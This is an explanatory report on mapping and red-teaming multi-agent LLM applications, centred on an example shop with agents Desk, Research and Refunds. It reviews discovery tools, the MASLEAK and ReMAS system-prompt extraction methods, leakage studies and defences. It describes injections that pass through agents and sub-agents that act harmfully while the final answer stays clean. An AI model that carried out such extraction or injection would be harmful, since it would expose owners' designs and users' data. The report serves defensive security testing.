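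Five runs look like a reasonable minimum, but 45% is an estimate from 20 runs. The true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 68%. At 23%, five runs would find the function only 73% of the time.

The calculation also depends on the runs being independent, which is a good assumption for only some failures. On the original agent, a single run missed both functions, which Samson attributes to a temporary error. A second run would very probably find them.

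For the Gmail functions, Samson blames the limit of five rounds. Suppose an agent has 30 tools, describes them in roughly the same order each time, and gets through about 12 in five rounds. Repeating the run may turn up another tool near the twelfth, but it won't reach the twenty-fifth. To find the later tools, the tester has to raise the limit or ask about them separately.

The results fit this explanation, since detection was perfect for the first nine functions and then fell steadily. A tester can check whether the explanation holds for another application by doubling the limit. If new tools appear, the old limit was excluding them, and repeated runs under that limit were not independent chances to find them.

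A higher limit costs more because each round calls both the target and the second model. Version 0.2.0 of the library reduces the cost by stopping when a round produces nothing new, according to its project page, *Agent Interrogator*. This could end a search too early if the target repeats itself for one round, so a tester with a large application should still make several runs.

### Missing tools and invented ones

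A tool's absence from the inventory is often only weak evidence that the tool doesn't exist. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that an agent can send email, and that one run would find the email tool 45% of the time if it exists. After one run that doesn't find it, the chance that the tool exists falls only to 35%. After five such independent runs, it falls to about 5%. But if the limit would hide the tool every time, the chance stays at 50% however often the tester repeats the run.

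Besides the limit, a tool can also be hidden because the program offers it only to signed-in customers. The agent's instructions may forbid it to discuss its tools, as Bedrock's default supervisor template does, or a filter may block the question before it reaches the agent. Agent Interrogator's developers still list ways around such filters among the features they want contributors to add. Samson's three targets were all versions of one deliberately weak program, so the detection rates are probably higher than a tester would get on a well-protected application.

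The control tested for the opposite mistake, reporting tools that don't exist. This didn't happen in any of the 20 runs, which is a good result, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The test was also easy, because an agent with no tools has little to describe, whereas one with ten real Gmail tools might claim an eleventh. A harder control would remove one function from a familiar set and check whether the interrogator still reported it.

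Some entries were false even for an agent that did have tools. In three of 20 runs, the inventory listed a function a second time under a garbled name, `checkGetUserTransactions`. Samson's version added a new entry when it learned more about a tool, instead of updating the old one.

Version 0.2.0 gives each function an identifier and merges entries that share one, keeping the fuller description and combining the parameters. But the identifier depends partly on the parameters, so a tool might still appear twice if a later answer includes a parameter that earlier answers left out. The identifiers also let a tester compare inventories from different runs or versions of an application, which would help show that a supplier had added a tool to its MCP server.

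A tester can check a surprising tool before adding it to the map by making an ordinary request that needs it. If Research's answers list an email tool, the tester can ask for a harmless message to be sent to an address they control. If the message arrives, the tester knows that the application can send email, but not which agent sent it or what the developer named the tool.

### When the tool is another agent

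A customer can talk only to Desk, the shop's orchestrator. If Desk calls its sub-agents as tools, a perfect interrogation of Desk would reveal three functions that each take a written request and return text. The resulting inventory would describe Research as a tool for finding product information and would omit `email_supplier`.

Samson acknowledges this gap and suggests future work on recursive questioning, where the interrogator would treat each agent it finds as a new target. The project page still lists recursive questioning of agents connected through A2A or MCP as a feature for contributors to add.

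Recursion is harder than running the same program again. Every question to Research has to go through Desk, which may reword it, answer it from its own description of Research or refuse to pass it on. The answer also comes back through Desk. Misses accumulate too. If the interrogator found each sub-agent in 95% of runs and, when it did, found each of that agent's tools 95% of the time, it would find a given tool one level down in about 90% of runs and two levels down in about 86%. And if two agents can call each other, the interrogator has to recognise an agent it has already questioned, or it will keep questioning the same two.

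### ZIRAN: finding the layout first

ZIRAN, a testing tool from TaoQ AI, starts with how the agents are arranged. ZIRAN's *Multi-Agent Coordination* describes three stages: the tool questions the agent that receives users' requests, tests each agent separately, and then sends attacks through the first agent to see whether they affect the others.

In the first stage, it tries to find out four things:

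- which other agents exist;
- each agent's role, such as supervisor, router or worker;
- how agents delegate, and in particular whether they pass on the whole context or only a task;
- whether the agents run in one program, communicate over a network or belong to different organisations.

ZIRAN classifies the result as one of five layouts. The shop would be a "supervisor" system, with one orchestrator and several workers. It then draws a graph with a node for each agent and a line for each delegation or trust boundary, and adds what it learns from the separate tests. ZIRAN puts the agent's name in each node's identifier, so two agents that both have a tool named `search` don't share a node.

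This is much closer to the map a tester needs than a list of Desk's functions is. But the four items don't include shared memories, even though ZIRAN has tests for poisoning them. It could therefore find all four of the shop's agents and still miss the route from Research to Refunds through the customer's file.

The second stage also needs more access than an ordinary customer has. The Python example connects the scanner separately to the supervisor and the worker, but the shop's customers can't connect directly to Research. A black-box tester can skip this stage with a command-line option and test everything through Desk, but then has to rely on Desk's description of what the other agents can do.

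If an agent supports MCP or A2A, a tester can read the server's tool list or the agent's card, which is better than depending on a model's description of what the agent can do. ZIRAN can check whether the agent at a given address supports either protocol.

ZIRAN also searches its graph for tools that are more dangerous together than separately. Its leading example is a coding sub-agent that can read files and open web addresses. Many developers would allow both, but a hostile instruction in one file could make the agent send another file to an outsider. For this check, ZIRAN reads the agent's definition without calling a model. The same check on Research would presumably flag `fetch_page` together with `email_supplier`.

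TaoQ AI doesn't seem to have published any measurement of how many agents ZIRAN finds, misses or falsely reports. The "coverage" figures in ZIRAN's *Benchmark Coverage Comparison* count the test cases in its library. A figure of 100% for an OWASP list means that ZIRAN has at least one test for every category, but it doesn't measure how well those tests work.

The April 2026 comparison lists 11 multi-agent cases, while the page on multi-agent testing lists 327. Labelling may explain the difference, because the comparison could count a case from the multi-agent file as prompt injection.

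The project is active, with version 0.44.0 released in November 2026. Versions after 0.42.0 are not open source, but anyone may still read and use their code, except to build a competing commercial product.

### Dreadnode: testing an application that reports on itself

Dreadnode, another security company, has a multi-agent testing method named ATLAS, which is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name. It starts by profiling the target's defences but doesn't produce a list of agents.

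According to Dreadnode's *Red Teaming an Agent*, ATLAS estimates six properties of the application, including how easily instructions pass from one agent to the next, how well agents' memories are separated, and how strictly the application controls its tools. It stores each estimate as a Dirichlet distribution, which in practice works like a set of tallies. If a property has several possible values, and the tally for value *k* starts at α*ₖ* and then gains *nₖ* observations, its estimated probability is

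(α*ₖ* + *nₖ*) / Σ*ⱼ*(α*ⱼ* + *nⱼ*)

In an invented example with only two values, delegation is either open or closed, and both tallies start at 1. If three attempts pass through and one doesn't, the estimate for "open" is 4/6, or 67%. ATLAS updates these estimates after each attempt and uses them to choose among eight kinds of attack.

Dreadnode's *Multi-Agent Systems* gets its information about agents from the application itself. It requires the owner to provide a web address that accepts a test message and returns the answer with every tool call, including the agent that made it, the arguments and the result. The reply can also include the agents involved and the number of boundaries the request crossed. The application must also be able to insert a test message into a tool's result or a message between agents. An outsider with only a chat window can't meet these requirements, so Dreadnode's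 method can't replace Agent Interrogator. It suits an owner who already has good records and wants to know which delegations are weak.

That owner gets excellent records. Dreadnode's *Attacking Multi-Agent Systems* shows how a trace records a test message's path from where it entered, through each delegation, to the final tool call. For most kinds of attack, a finding counts only if a dangerous tool ran. The owner can also add rules about the tool's arguments, so in the shop, an email to a stranger would count as a failure but one to a real supplier would pass.

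When an agent agrees to a harmful request but no tool runs, ATLAS also retries by inserting the request into a message between agents. As with AgentSeer's inserted messages, success shows that the agent is weak, but not that an outsider could get text into such a message.

*ATLAS: Adaptive Topology-Level Attack Synthesis for Probing Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested ATLAS on 25 attack goals in four business scenarios, with four target models. ATLAS succeeded 85.9% of the time and needed 5.7 queries per goal. GOAT, the best of three earlier methods, succeeded 82.5% of the time and needed 10.7 queries. The success rates are close, so ATLAS's main advantage is that it needs about half as many queries.

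Attack success depended far more on the target model than on the method. In a comparison of ten models, attacks succeeded 62.9% of the time against GPT-4.1, 38.6% against the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 0.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

None of these figures measure how completely a tester could map an application. Samson's design would work for that too. A tester would run the discovery 20 times on an application with a known layout and count the agents and tools the discovery finds, misses and invents. Dreadnode's practice targets would be convenient for this. Dreadnode's *Multi-Agent Red Teaming* describes several that chain three agents, each with more privileges than the one before. The tester could give ZIRAN only the text of the targets' replies and then compare its graph with the real one.

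### PyRIT and simulated agents

General testing tools don't do this kind of mapping. Microsoft's PyRIT can hold long conversations with a target and adjust each message to the last reply, but it doesn't model an agent's state, permissions or tool execution, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) explains.

The Alliance connected PyRIT to GPT-4 and to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services, so any roles and permissions in these tests exist only in the conversation. In a test of role escalation, for example, PyRIT can tell a model that it has temporarily become an administrator, end that role, and check whether the model still writes as though it had administrator rights. This tests whether the model is easily confused about its role, but not whether the shop's payment system would accept a refund from Research, because no payment system is involved.

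PyRIT's terminology can also mislead someone drawing a map. Its "orchestrators" are attack strategies for choosing what to send next, and are unrelated to agents like Desk. Three orchestrators in a log may be three ways of attacking a single model.

PyRIT and Agent Interrogator could still work well together. PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns, so its users have to prepare their own test messages, and they could use Agent Interrogator's inventory to see which tools and parameters to test.

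## MASLEAK and ReMAS: inferring hidden agents from final answers

Agent Interrogator sends questions only to the agent a tester can reach. In *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the AgentFlow team) tried to recover a whole application from its final answers: the number of agents, how they are connected, and each agent's system prompt, task instructions and tools. With their method, MASLEAK, the attacker starts with only a general idea of what the application does, such as giving financial advice, then sends messages to the first agent and reads what the last one returns.

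The researchers were mainly worried about competitors copying a developer's design. They also pointed out that many known attacks require inside knowledge of an application, which this method could supply.

### Reach, disclosure and survival

As with the planted forum comment, an outsider sees a result only if three things happen: the query reaches the hidden agent, the agent discloses the information, and the disclosure survives every later agent. The chance of success is therefore a product:

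P(extract) = P(reach) × P(disclose) × P(survive)

Each factor is conditional on the previous step having happened, so the formula holds even if the three steps aren't independent. If the factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the tester sees the information in 36% of attempts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36).

Someone stealing a system prompt needs all three steps to succeed. But if the sub-agent's misbehaviour is an action, such as Research's email to the stranger, the harm is done after the second step. With the same numbers, harm occurs in 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of attempts and shows in the final answer in 0.36, so a test that reads only final answers misses half the harmful attempts. In general, it misses a fraction 1 − P(survive) of them, whatever the other two factors are.

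An owner can use this to correct black-box results. With tracing on, the team counts how often a known sub-agent failure leaves any sign in the final answer. If half of these failures leave a sign and 50 black-box tests show none, the rate of visible failures could still be about 6%, and the real rate about 12%. This correction works only for failures of the same kind. If an injection contains instructions to hide what the agent did, the share that leaves a sign may be close to zero, and even a long series of clean answers is no reassurance.

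*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured a similar gap in 4,979 runs of applications with an orchestrator and sub-agents. The tasks came from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and the five models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers counted a leak whenever private information that the task didn't require appeared in the final answer, a message between agents or shared memory. They found leaks in the final answer in 27.2% of runs, and in at least one of the three places in 68.9%.

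The difference is the 41.7% of all runs that leaked internally but gave a clean answer. These make up about three in five of the runs that leaked, though *AgentLeak*'s abstract describes this as missing 41.7% of violations. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned a proper appointment confirmation.

Most of these leaks stayed inside the application, so they are less serious than Research's email. But they show that final answers can mislead when comparing designs. Single agents leaked in 43.2% of final answers, so a tester who read only the answers would have concluded that the multi-agent versions were safer.

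### What MASLEAK recovered

Each MASLEAK query is designed to raise all three probabilities by asking the receiving agent to describe itself, keep what earlier agents disclosed, and pass the request on. Wang and colleagues compare this to a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine. To filter out invented details, the method sends several queries, usually fewer than ten, and keeps what the answers have in common. It counts agents by their names. It infers the layout from the order in which agents appear in the answer, then adjusts it using each agent's account of who sent it work.

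The main test used 810 automatically generated applications for software, finance and medicine, each with three to six agents. Each used one of five layouts: a chain, a star, a tree, a complete graph in which every pair of agents is connected, or a random graph. These are the average scores for the four models that ran the agents, where 1 is perfect.

| What MASLEAK tried to recover | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
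|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (F1) | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| Layout (similarity) | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.887 |
| System prompts (similar meaning) | 0.728 | 0.853 | 0.775 | 0.723 |
| System prompts (exact text) | 0.573 | 0.724 | 0.597 | 0.523 |
| Task instructions (similar meaning) | 0.760 | 0.890 | 0.727 | 0.846 |
| Task instructions (exact text) | 0.644 | 0.802 | 0.598 | 0.665 |
| Tools (correct identification) | 0.352 | 0.567 | 0.711 | 0.442 |

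The F1 score penalises both missed agents and invented ones. If an application has *n* agents and a tester reports *k*, of which *m* are real, then

F1 = 2*m* / (*n* + *k*)

A tester who reported that the shop had Desk, Orders, Research and a nonexistent Billing agent would get the number of agents right but score an F1 of only 6/8, or 0.75.

A program scores similarity of meaning by converting the real and recovered texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. The exact-text score is stricter because the recovered text must contain the whole original, although extra text around it is not penalized. The abstract's 87% success rate for prompts and instructions appears to be GPT-4o's average for similar meaning. GPT-4o's exact-text rates were 72% and 80%, and the other models' were lower.

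Tools were the hardest to recover, even though the test made recovering them easier than it would be in practice. The researchers built the applications from 21 common tools, and MASLEAK matched each recovered description to the closest entry in a pool of known tools. That pool would not contain a tool written for one application, such as the shop's `save_note`.

Most of the tool errors were omissions. When an extraction succeeded, MASLEAK identified the tool correctly more than 93% of the time. A tool on such a map is therefore probably real, but as with Agent Interrogator, a tool's absence from the map is weak evidence that the application lacks it.

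The high scores for finding agents also depend on these applications sending each query through every agent along a fixed route, which gives each agent a chance to add its name. In the shop, Research runs only when Desk calls it, so a query that Desk answers alone would reveal nothing about Research.

### How a layout score can flatter a bad map

The layout score is based on graph edit distance, the smallest number of additions and deletions that turns one graph into another. If this distance is *d* and the largest possible distance is *d*ₘₐₓ, then

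similarity = 1 − *d* / *d*ₘₐₓ

*Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to hide an application's layout, uses a similar score. Its *d*ₘₐₓ is the number of edits needed to delete one whole graph and build the other. The shop has four agents and three delegations, all from Desk. If a tester's map also has four agents and three lines, *d*ₘₐₓ is 7 + 7 = 14. Here is how three wrong maps would score.

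| Lines on the tester's map | Edits needed | Layout similarity | F1 for lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk → Orders, Desk → Research, Research → Refunds | 2 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Desk → Orders → Refunds → Research | 4 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Research → Desk, Research → Orders, Research → Refunds | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first map scores 0.86 even though it includes a nonexistent delegation from Research to Refunds, which would be the most alarming line on the map if it were real. The third map shows the wrong agent in charge and has no correct lines, but its similarity is perfect because this version of the score ignores which agent is which. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether their score also does this.

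The two scores can move in opposite directions. In one of Cheung and colleagues' tests, an attacker tried to improve a map by discarding suspicious messages. Layout similarity rose because the map came closer to the right size, but the F1 for lines fell from 0.63 to about 0.50.

MASLEAK's layout scores may somewhat overstate its accuracy. On complete graphs, they ranged from 0.77 to 0.84. In a complete graph of four agents, each agent sends its output to all the later ones. A tester who got the order right but drew a simple chain would find only three of the six lines, yet would score 0.82 by Cheung and colleagues' formula. Since MASLEAK starts from a chain, it may have recovered little more than the agents' order on complete graphs. This is only a suspicion, because the two teams may calculate *d*ₘₐₓ differently. F1 for lines is the more useful score for security testing because a delegation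 path consists of particular lines between particular agents.

### Older methods and larger applications

Wang and colleagues also adapted four methods designed to attack single agents. On a smaller set of applications running GPT-4o-mini, these methods scored between 0.010 and 0.091 overall, compared with 0.743 for MASLEAK. The overall score is the average of the seven rows in the table above. None of the four methods recovered any system prompt exactly.

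The older methods failed mainly because they were built to maximise disclosure. An agent might reveal its instructions, but the next agent would drop them as irrelevant. The researchers did give the older methods basic instructions for passing information along. Because the researchers were adapting methods that competed with their own, the gap may be somewhat exaggerated, but it is too large to be explained by that alone.

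MASLEAK's scores also fell gradually as applications grew from three agents to six, most clearly for system prompts. Most measures stayed above 0.6. The product of probabilities suggests why. In a chain of *n* agents, the agents before the target must pass on the request and the agents after it must preserve the answer. That makes *n* − 1 agents in total, wherever the target is in the chain. If each does its part with probability *r*, then

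P(extract) = P(disclose) × *r*ⁿ⁻¹

With *r* = 0.9, the second factor is 0.81 for three agents and 0.59 for six. A larger application can therefore look safer from outside even if each of its agents is just as likely to disclose its instructions.

The team then tried 20 applications that were closer to real use. Ten were public CrewAI examples, which the team ran on its own computers. PhD students created the other ten for the study on Coze, a commercial platform for building agents. The average overall scores were 0.792 for the CrewAI examples and 0.814 for the Coze applications, similar to those for the generated applications. Neither set shows how well MASLEAK would work against a product that a company had designed and protected.

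Results vary widely around the averages. For two of the CrewAI applications, which handle recruitment and job postings, MASLEAK found every agent and the exact layout but none of the tools. For a screenplay-writing application, its F1 for agents was only 0.571. An outsider's map can therefore be accurate in some parts and empty in others, and the outsider has no ground truth to tell which.

### When a model fills in the missing lines

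*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to guess the missing parts of a partial map. Like MASLEAK, its method sends agents questions about their roles and neighbours and reads the final answers. After several rounds, the model combines the results into one graph. It merges agents with similar descriptions, settles disagreements by majority, and adds plausible roles and connections where the graph has obvious gaps.

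The team tested this on three frameworks, including Magentic-One, with GPT-4o and five layouts. The average F1 was 0.944 for agents and 0.939 for the connections between them, or 0.941 combined. Chains were the easiest to infer, with combined scores from 0.983 to 1.000. Stars and trees scored between 0.897 and 0.926.

These scores are good, and they measure individual connections rather than the map's overall shape. But Liang and colleagues don't report how many connections the model guessed or how many on their maps were invented, and F1 doesn't distinguish invented connections from missed ones. Suppose an application has eight connections. A map with all eight and one invented connection has an F1 of 0.94, while a map with seven and none invented has an F1 of 0.93. With the first map, a developer might try to fix a connection that doesn't exist, while with the second they might leave a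 dangerous one untested. A model also matched the recovered agents' names to the real ones before scoring, which could introduce further errors.

Invented connections are especially troublesome in security work because they are plausible. A model fills gaps with what such applications usually contain, so it might well infer that a customer-service orchestrator can call a refund agent, but it is unlikely to infer that Research can influence Refunds through notes in a customer's file. Guessing therefore tends to add ordinary connections and omit the unusual ones, which a tester most needs to find. It also fills the gaps that would have prompted the tester to keep looking.

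Majority voting has a similar weakness. If each of five rounds independently gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if a model makes the same plausible mistake in every round, the vote returns that mistake. Voting can also delete a real connection. Suppose Desk hands off to a fraud agent only for large refunds. If only one of the five rounds triggers that handoff, the other four will outvote it and the fraud agent will be left off the map.

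A tester can avoid much of this by keeping minority answers and labelling each line as coming from a trace, an agent's own account, or a model's guess. The next lines to test are those without a trace.

Cheung and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the agents' messages, in order, and asked it to infer who had received whose output. Its F1 for lines between agents was just over 0.62, even though it had far more information than final answers normally contain. CIA, a method built for this task, looks for overlaps in meaning between messages and scored over 0.87 under the most favourable settings. A strong general model may therefore be a poor substitute for a specialised method.

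Even an imperfect map can help an attacker considerably. Liang and colleagues used theirs to plan attacks that started with a hostile page or document and passed instructions through several agents to one that could run commands. In one setup, a tree of Magentic-One agents running GPT-4o, harmful attacks succeeded 46% of the time with the map and 6% without it. The researchers conclude that hiding the layout is weak protection.

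### ReMAS: reaching one sub-agent through an orchestrator

MASLEAK's queries travel through every agent, but many applications have an orchestrator that picks one sub-agent and may reword the request, as a Bedrock supervisor can. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ReMAS, a method for this design that aims to extract the system prompt of one chosen sub-agent.

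Either step can defeat a test designed for a single model. PAIR and TAP, two automated attacks on single models, extracted the intended prompt in only 6% and 4% of attempts when an orchestrator stood in front of the sub-agent. They succeeded in 47% and 46% of attempts against a different design, in which one agent drafts an answer and others review it.

ReMAS trains two models to write test messages. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from the score, or reward, that each one receives. The first model learns to rewrite a message so that the target sub-agent is more likely to disclose its system prompt. The second learns to present that message so that the orchestrator chooses the target sub-agent and forwards the text with few changes. The second model gets no reward if a different sub-agent runs.

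The test covered seven kinds of sub-agent, such as coding, translation and search, with 100 attempts for each. This table gives the averages. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Method | Reached the intended sub-agent | Extracted its prompt | Extracted it once there |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 24% | 6% | 26% |
| TAP | 20% | 4% | 21% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 62% | 21% | 34% |
| ReMAS | 99% | 81% | 81% |

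Each orchestrator had three sub-agents to choose from, so picking one at random would have reached the right one a third of the time. PAIR and TAP reached it less often. If a tester used PAIR and saw no disclosure, about three-quarters of the attempts would provide no evidence about the sub-agent, because they never reached it.

AutoDAN-Turbo, another single-model method, keeps a library of strategies that worked before. ReMAS was 1.6 times as likely as AutoDAN-Turbo to reach the sub-agent and 2.4 times as likely to extract the prompt once it did, so both of ReMAS's trained models contributed. ReMAS's success rate ranged from 62% for search agents to 89% for coding and music agents.

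These figures don't measure survival, the third factor in MASLEAK's formula. In ReMAS's applications, the chosen sub-agent answers the user directly, as it would after a handoff, so no later agent can remove the disclosure. In the shop, Desk writes the final answer and could omit the disclosure. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted a partial or paraphrased prompt as a success, so the 81% isn't comparable with MASLEAK's exact-text scores.

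ReMAS also needs more help than its black-box label suggests:

- The tester must already know the sub-agent's name or general function. ReMAS reaches known agents and doesn't discover new ones.
- Training requires a stand-in application that reveals which sub-agent ran and what text it received. The final test doesn't use these signals, but GPT-4o wrote the system prompts for both the training and test applications, so the two sets probably resembled each other closely.
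- All the target applications ran on open models with about seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind most commercial products.

Jia and colleagues trained ReMAS on applications running Qwen3-8B and then tested it on four other small models. It still reached the intended sub-agent about 99% of the time, but extracted the prompt in only 48–64% of attempts. Steering an orchestrator seems to transfer between models better than extracting a sub-agent's prompt. It is unknown whether either transfers to current frontier models. GPT-5.5 resisted every injection in MultiAgentDojo, which is a reason for doubt, although those attacks tried to trigger actions rather than extract prompts.

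The steering half may be more useful to an application's owner. The owner can supply the training signals from a test copy and use the result to send harmless test messages to each sub-agent. This would show, without extracting anything, which sub-agents an ordinary user can reach with nearly unaltered text.

### Defences against prompt and layout extraction

Instructing agents to refuse gave little protection. ReMAS achieved its 81% success rate even though every sub-agent's system prompt told it to keep its instructions confidential. Refusal instructions lowered MASLEAK's overall score only from 0.743 to 0.704. Jia and colleagues tested no stronger defence.

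Wang and colleagues tried five more defences, all designed for single agents. Three change the text the model receives by putting markers around the user's message, repeating the agent's task after it, or warning the model about malicious users. These lowered the rate of exact system-prompt recovery from 62% to between 46% and 48%. The other two try to detect an attack. A check of whether an agent still follows a known instruction missed 82% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless cases. A check for unusual text missed 72% of attacks and wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless cases. These defences mostly examine one message or one agent, while MASLEAK's queries spread through the agents' normal exchanges.

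A developer could also block questions about agents' names, which both MASLEAK and Liang and colleagues' method rely on. *WebWeaver* (2026) warns that simple keyword filters easily defeat such questions, and it infers how agents are connected from the content of their conversations instead. But its attacker controls one of the agents, and a customer using a chat window doesn't have that access.

Liang and colleagues' defence, T-Guard, is designed to limit what outsiders can do if they learn the layout. It compares what a web-reading agent reports with what the page visibly shows, gives each agent a trust score that also depends on its neighbours, and prevents agents with low scores from taking risky actions. In tests on Magentic-One with GPT-4o, the average success rate of the researchers' attacks fell from 48.4% to 5.2%. The study describes this as blocking 94.8% of attacks, but that figure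 includes attacks that would have failed anyway. The check on incoming pages and files also flagged 3–4% of harmless inputs, and the application handled about 8% fewer requests.

Two later defences try to make an outsider's map inaccurate. *Illusion* has some agents send plausible but unnecessary messages to others, which creates decoy connections. CIA's F1 for connections fell from over 0.87 to 0.62, and GPT-5.4's fell from over 0.62 to below 0.38. Three decoys added about 1,000 tokens. In 16 of 18 test settings, Cheung and colleagues could show that the application's accuracy had not dropped by more than five percentage points.

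*Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves the real connections unchanged and rewrites what an outsider could see to fit a false graph. On one set of applications, CIA's F1 was between 0.39 and 0.52 with this defence, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 when warnings or markers were put in the prompts instead. The defence works only if the real messages stay hidden, and Cheung and colleagues point out that attackers may obtain them in other ways.

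Neither kind of decoy removes a dangerous permission, such as Research's freedom to email anyone. Decoys also mislead the owner's black-box testers, who may report routes that don't exist or spend time on them. An owner who uses decoys should give testers the real graph, or at least check their findings against it.
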